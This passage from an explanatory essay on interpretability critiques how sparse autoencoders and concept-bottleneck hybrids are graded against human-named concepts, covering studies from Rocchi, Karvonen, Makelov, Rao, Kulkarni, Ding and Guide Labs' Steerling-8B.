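Suppose an SAE has two directions in a plane, $d_1 = (0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_2 = (0.5, -0.87)$, which lie 60 degrees above and below the horizontal. Without the penalty, three named directions would score as follows:

| Named direction | Best combination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $d_1 + d_2$ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | $0.87\,d_1$ | 0.75 |
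| (−1, 0) | nothing | 0 |

The first concept has perfect coverage, but its cosine similarity with each SAE direction is only 0.5, so an auditor looking for a single feature that represents it wouldn't find one. The last row shows that a concept and its opposite can get very different scores. If (1, 0) is "female" and (−1, 0) is "male", this SAE covers "female" completely and "male" not at all, although a reading along either direction determines the reading along the other.

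Because coverage can't show whether individual directions match, Rocchi and colleagues add three measures. Geometric alignment is the average, over all SAE directions, of each one's highest correlation with any named direction. Activation alignment is the same average, computed from the strengths of features and concepts across many images. In practice, both use the 20 best matches instead of only the best. $R^2$ measures how well a linear map can predict all the bottleneck's concept scores from the SAE's feature strengths.

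### Why a random dictionary covers more

Rocchi and colleagues tried these measures on three image-recognition networks, none of which generates anything. Their named concepts were 168 attributes of birds and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. As a check, they also graded SAEs with random weights:

| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random |
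|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random SAE had much higher coverage in every combination, including the two not shown here. The researchers explain that random directions are more spread out, so their cone is larger. The effect is strong in these tests because the dictionaries had twice as many entries as the layer has dimensions. A theorem published by J. G. Wendel in 1962 implies that the cone of that many random directions has an even chance of filling the whole space, and with noticeably more directions it almost certainly does. When the cone fills the space, only the penalty on the weights keeps coverage below 1.

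A second reason may be that the two sets of directions serve different purposes. The bottleneck's directions are classifier weights used to detect a concept, while the SAE adds up its directions to rebuild the activation. In the earlier example with a concept along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (0.6, 0.8), the widest-margin classifier has weights (0.8, −0.6). An SAE that had found both true directions exactly could rebuild only the (0.8, 0) part of those weights, so its coverage would be 0.64. Low coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE missed the concept.

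$R^2$ separates trained from random SAEs better, but it can also be misleading. Some of the larger SAEs scored exactly 1.00 on the bird photographs. There are only about 6,000 photographs for training and slightly fewer for testing, and a linear map with 8,192 inputs can fit almost any set of scores for so few examples. Rocchi and colleagues also compared a trained SAE with a bottleneck made of random directions. The $R^2$ was still 0.71, compared with 0.96 for the real bird concepts, so the difference of 0.25 is better evidence of agreement than the 0.96 alone.

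The researchers then varied the sparsity and size of TopK SAEs. With more active features, coverage rose and geometric alignment usually fell. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, raising the share of dictionary features that were active from 0.12% to 10% raised coverage from 0.01 to 0.92 and lowered geometric alignment from 0.18 to 0.07. They judge the balance to be best between these extremes, at about 1% to 5% in their tables.

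On the same network and images, they measured coverage of 0.01 with two dictionary entries per dimension, 0.05 with four and 0.70 with eight. These results don't support their claim that coverage levels off beyond about two entries per dimension, the size they recommend. The rise also doesn't prove that larger dictionaries find more human concepts, because larger random dictionaries have larger cones too. Testing that would require a random baseline at each size.

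### Grading against known answers

Two studies from 2024 used named concepts with known correct answers. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on language models that had been trained on records of chess and Othello games. A program can determine from the moves whether, for example, a white knight is on F3, so the researchers could check hundreds of such properties exactly.

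They gave each dictionary two scores. The first measures how well the best single feature for each property detects it, using F1, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds). The second measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt using only features that indicate some property with at least 95% precision. SAEs trained on the real networks did much better than SAEs trained on networks with random weights, but linear probes did better still.

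Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to the sentences in which John gives something to Mary and GPT-2 Small has to predict her name. Three attributes matter: the name that is repeated, the name that isn't, and the order in which the two first appear. The researchers computed a vector for each value of each attribute from labelled sentences. These vectors form a supervised dictionary, which approximates an activation as the overall average plus one vector per attribute. To edit a name, they subtracted its vector and added the vector for another name.

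Before using this dictionary as a standard for comparison, they tested it on the network. GPT-2 could still do the task with activations rebuilt from the supervised vectors, and editing those vectors changed its behaviour as expected. SAEs also found interpretable features for the task but gave less control. Sometimes a feature with a slightly larger effect on the activation hid another that mattered for the answer. Other times, the SAE split a simple two-way attribute, such as the order of the names, into many features that were harder to interpret.

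### The circularity objection

A discovered dictionary graded by human concepts scores well for finding what people already expected. Developers who choose their SAEs by this grade may lose the unexpected features they were using an SAE to find.

The Othello network shows how this could happen. Suppose an SAE has a feature that is active exactly when the disc on D1 belongs to the player about to move, and the feature is graded on the property "D1 is black". Assume also that black and white discs are equally common on D1 whichever player is to move. Half of the discs that activate the feature are black, and the feature is active for half of all black discs, so its F1 is 0.5. A feature that is active whenever D1 is occupied has the same precision but perfect recall, so its F1 is 0.67. The feature with no information about who owns the disc would therefore score higher than the one that matches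 the network's own concept.

Rocchi and colleagues reply that a bottleneck is only a partial reference. It lists concepts that should be present, and a good SAE should contain a small subset of directions that recovers them. The other directions can represent anything else. They describe a high score as agreement with one particular set of human concepts, and don't treat those concepts as the truth. They add that an image feature, unlike a feature in a language model, has no words attached, so people have to supply its meaning.

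This is a good defence of coverage and $R^2$, which start from the named concepts and don't penalise extra features. It doesn't work for the two alignment scores, because they average over all SAE directions. If 10 of 100 directions match a named concept perfectly and the other 90 have a correlation of 0.1 with the nearest concept, the average is 0.19. Deleting the 90 would raise the average to 1, so an SAE can score higher by finding fewer features.

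The grade also depends on how many named concepts are on the list. In an experiment with photographs of huskies and wolves, Rocchi and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and changed only that number. Coverage was 0.71 with 70 concepts and 0.57 with either 35 or 10.

A partial reference is more useful for finding an SAE's faults than for approving it. If other tests have shown that a network uses a concept and an SAE has no features for it, the SAE is missing something, no matter who thought of the concept. Makelov and colleagues' reference is the strongest of the three for this purpose because they had shown that the network could do the task with the named attributes alone, but it covers only one narrow task. Even then, an auditor couldn't tell from a perfect score whether the SAE's remaining features are real.

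### Naming every feature

Other researchers combine the two approaches in one system. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in the same space. They compared each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and named the feature after the closest word. They then used the named features as a concept bottleneck and trained a linear classifier on them for each of several image collections.

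The features kept nearly all the information that the classifiers needed. With one version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet was 79.5%, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on the original activations. The names were also good enough to help correct a classifier's reliance on the background. In one collection of training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so a classifier could learn to use the background instead of the bird. Rao and colleagues limited the classifier to five features per class and then removed those whose names had nothing to do with birds. Accuracy on land birds photographed over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%.

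However, every feature gets a name, even if no word fits. In a user study, people found the images for a feature less consistent when its direction was far from the nearest word. The vocabulary also determines how specific the names are. Two features were both called "bridges" until the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary. When they removed the word "bridge" instead, the features' names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of those types. An auditor who saw only the label "lisbon" might think the model had recognised a city. This system has no part set aside for unnamed concepts, so a poor match between a feature's direction and its name is the main sign that the vocabulary lacks a suitable word.

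### Deleting features and adding concepts

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, start with an SAE, delete its least useful features and add units for concepts the user wants. Their SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on the CLIP image encoder used in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. An automatic tool gave each feature a label from a fixed list and scored the match. To score steering, the researchers showed LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked what the picture showed. They compared the one-word answer with the feature's label.

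Of the features, 38.7% were above average on interpretability, 43.9% on steering, and 18.8% on both. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both. A well-labelled feature was therefore only slightly more likely than others to steer well.

The SAE also seemed to lack many concepts. The tool used 96% of the labels on a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of those on a list of 20,000 common words. The 28% figure probably overstates how much the SAE lacks, because a label counts as present only if it is the best match for at least one feature. On a long list, "automobile" could count as missing just because "car" always matched slightly better. The 96% figure may be too high, because every feature gets its best available label even if the match is poor.

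Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and froze them. Next to these they trained a bottleneck with one unit for each requested concept that the remaining features lacked. The new units had to match CLIP's own judgement of whether the concept was in the image, and also help to rebuild the activation. The average scores were:

| Units | Interpretability | Steering |
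|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New named units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete hybrid | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Almost all of the improvement in these averages came from deleting features. The new units had the best labels but steered less well than the features that were kept. In UnCLIP, an image generator, the hybrid raised the average steering score only from 0.654 to 0.664.

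Deleting more than half of the dictionary may make sense for a user who wants good controls, but it removes many features that might represent a concept an auditor didn't expect. Both scores depend on the label, so a feature with no good match on the list is likely to score badly on both. For example, "left edge of the main object", which Surkov and colleagues found in an image generator, would be a likely candidate for deletion. An auditor could still use this hybrid by examining the deleted features separately.

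### Learning the named part first

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, work in the opposite order. They train units for named concepts first and then let other units learn what is left. Each named unit has to predict both whether its concept is in the image and where. A vision-language model and a segmentation model supply the answers, so nobody has to label the images by hand. A second network rebuilds the activation $h$ from these predictions as well as it can, giving $\hat h_{\text{named}}$. The researchers freeze this part and train 36 free units, with strengths $f$, to reduce

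$$\lVert \hat h_{\text{named}} + \hat h_{\text{free}} - h\rVert^2 + \lVert f\rVert_1$$

where $\hat h_{\text{free}}$ is the part of the activation rebuilt from the free units.

They tested the method on image classifiers. Because the named concepts for one network were all parts of faces, the named part should rebuild the face better than the background. In three layers, its error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as large on the background as on the face. For an earlier method trained only on whether each concept was present, the ratio was about 1. Changing the scores of the named units could also change the network's answer. When the network mistook a man for a woman, raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" often corrected the mistake.

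The training objective above doesn't guarantee the clean separation that Ding and colleagues describe between the named and free parts. The free units learn whatever the named part failed to rebuild, which can include details of the named concepts. For example, if the score and position for "beard" don't capture the beard's colour, a free unit can reduce the error by representing it.

The evidence that the free units are meaningful consists of four examples that the researchers found by manual search, each with the eight images that activated it most. These examples show that some free units have a recognisable meaning, but not how many of the 36 do or whether the classifier uses them.

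### A language model with a built-in list

The largest hybrid so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they trained it from the start with a concept layer just before the output. The layer splits the final activation into three parts:

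$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

The named part has about 33,000 concepts. An automatic system extracted them from millions of documents, so software wrote most of this list. The system then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. The discovered part has about 100,000 concepts, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026).

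Steerling's output layer is linear, so the model's score for each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, discovered features and a residual. The residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over, so any SAE or list of axes could give an exact sum in the same way. Steerling differs because its training randomly dropped parts of the residual, which discouraged the model from relying on it.

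Madsen and colleagues measure the result as

$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

averaged over many predictions. Guide Labs reports a value of over 84%. Three invented cases show what this number leaves open:

| Named | Discovered | Residual | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 5 | −5 | 1 | 91% |

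In the first case, the model relies mostly on named concepts, and in the second mostly on discovered ones. In the third, the named and discovered parts cancel out, so the token's score comes entirely from the residual even though the share is 91%. Removing the residual was a more direct test, and it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Removing only the discovered part would show how far the model depends on concepts that were not on the list.

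The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the further concern that training the concept units to match labels might make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern, since an active named concept always adds something to the scores. But the discovered part could cancel that contribution, as in the third case. The units could also carry extra information, which is the leakage problem discussed earlier. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues used the correct labels instead of the model's own concept predictions for much of the training.

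They also penalised correlation between the named and discovered parts, but this doesn't rule out a duplicate in another form. In Othello, for example, a disc's owner and whose turn it is together determine the disc's colour, even though neither need correlate with it alone.

### Who audits the free part?

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures as they trained larger models, and all four improved. Two apply only to the named part and measure how well the model detects its concepts and how well the tokens each concept promotes match its label. The other two measure how correlated the named and discovered parts are and how much they contribute together. None of the four tests whether an individual discovered concept has a consistent meaning.

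There is also less reason to expect this than with an SAE. The discovered part is trained to reconstruct what the correct named concepts leave over, and none of the four training losses rewards sparsity, which helps an SAE settle on one dictionary. Guide Labs has published a separate post on finding human-understandable concepts in Steerling-8B, so the company has not ignored the question. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a first step and not fully transparent. The concept layer explains how the final activation becomes a choice of token, but not how the earlier layers produced that activation.

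Even so, Steerling's design makes the free part easier to audit than an ordinary language model. For any answer, an auditor can rank the discovered concepts by how much each contributed to the chosen tokens. The auditor can then run the usual tests on the highest-ranked ones, such as whether they respond to paraphrases and whether removing them changes the answer. If a concept has a clear meaning, the developer can add it to the named list for the next model. If it has a large effect but nobody can say what it means, the auditor at least knows which answers depend on it.
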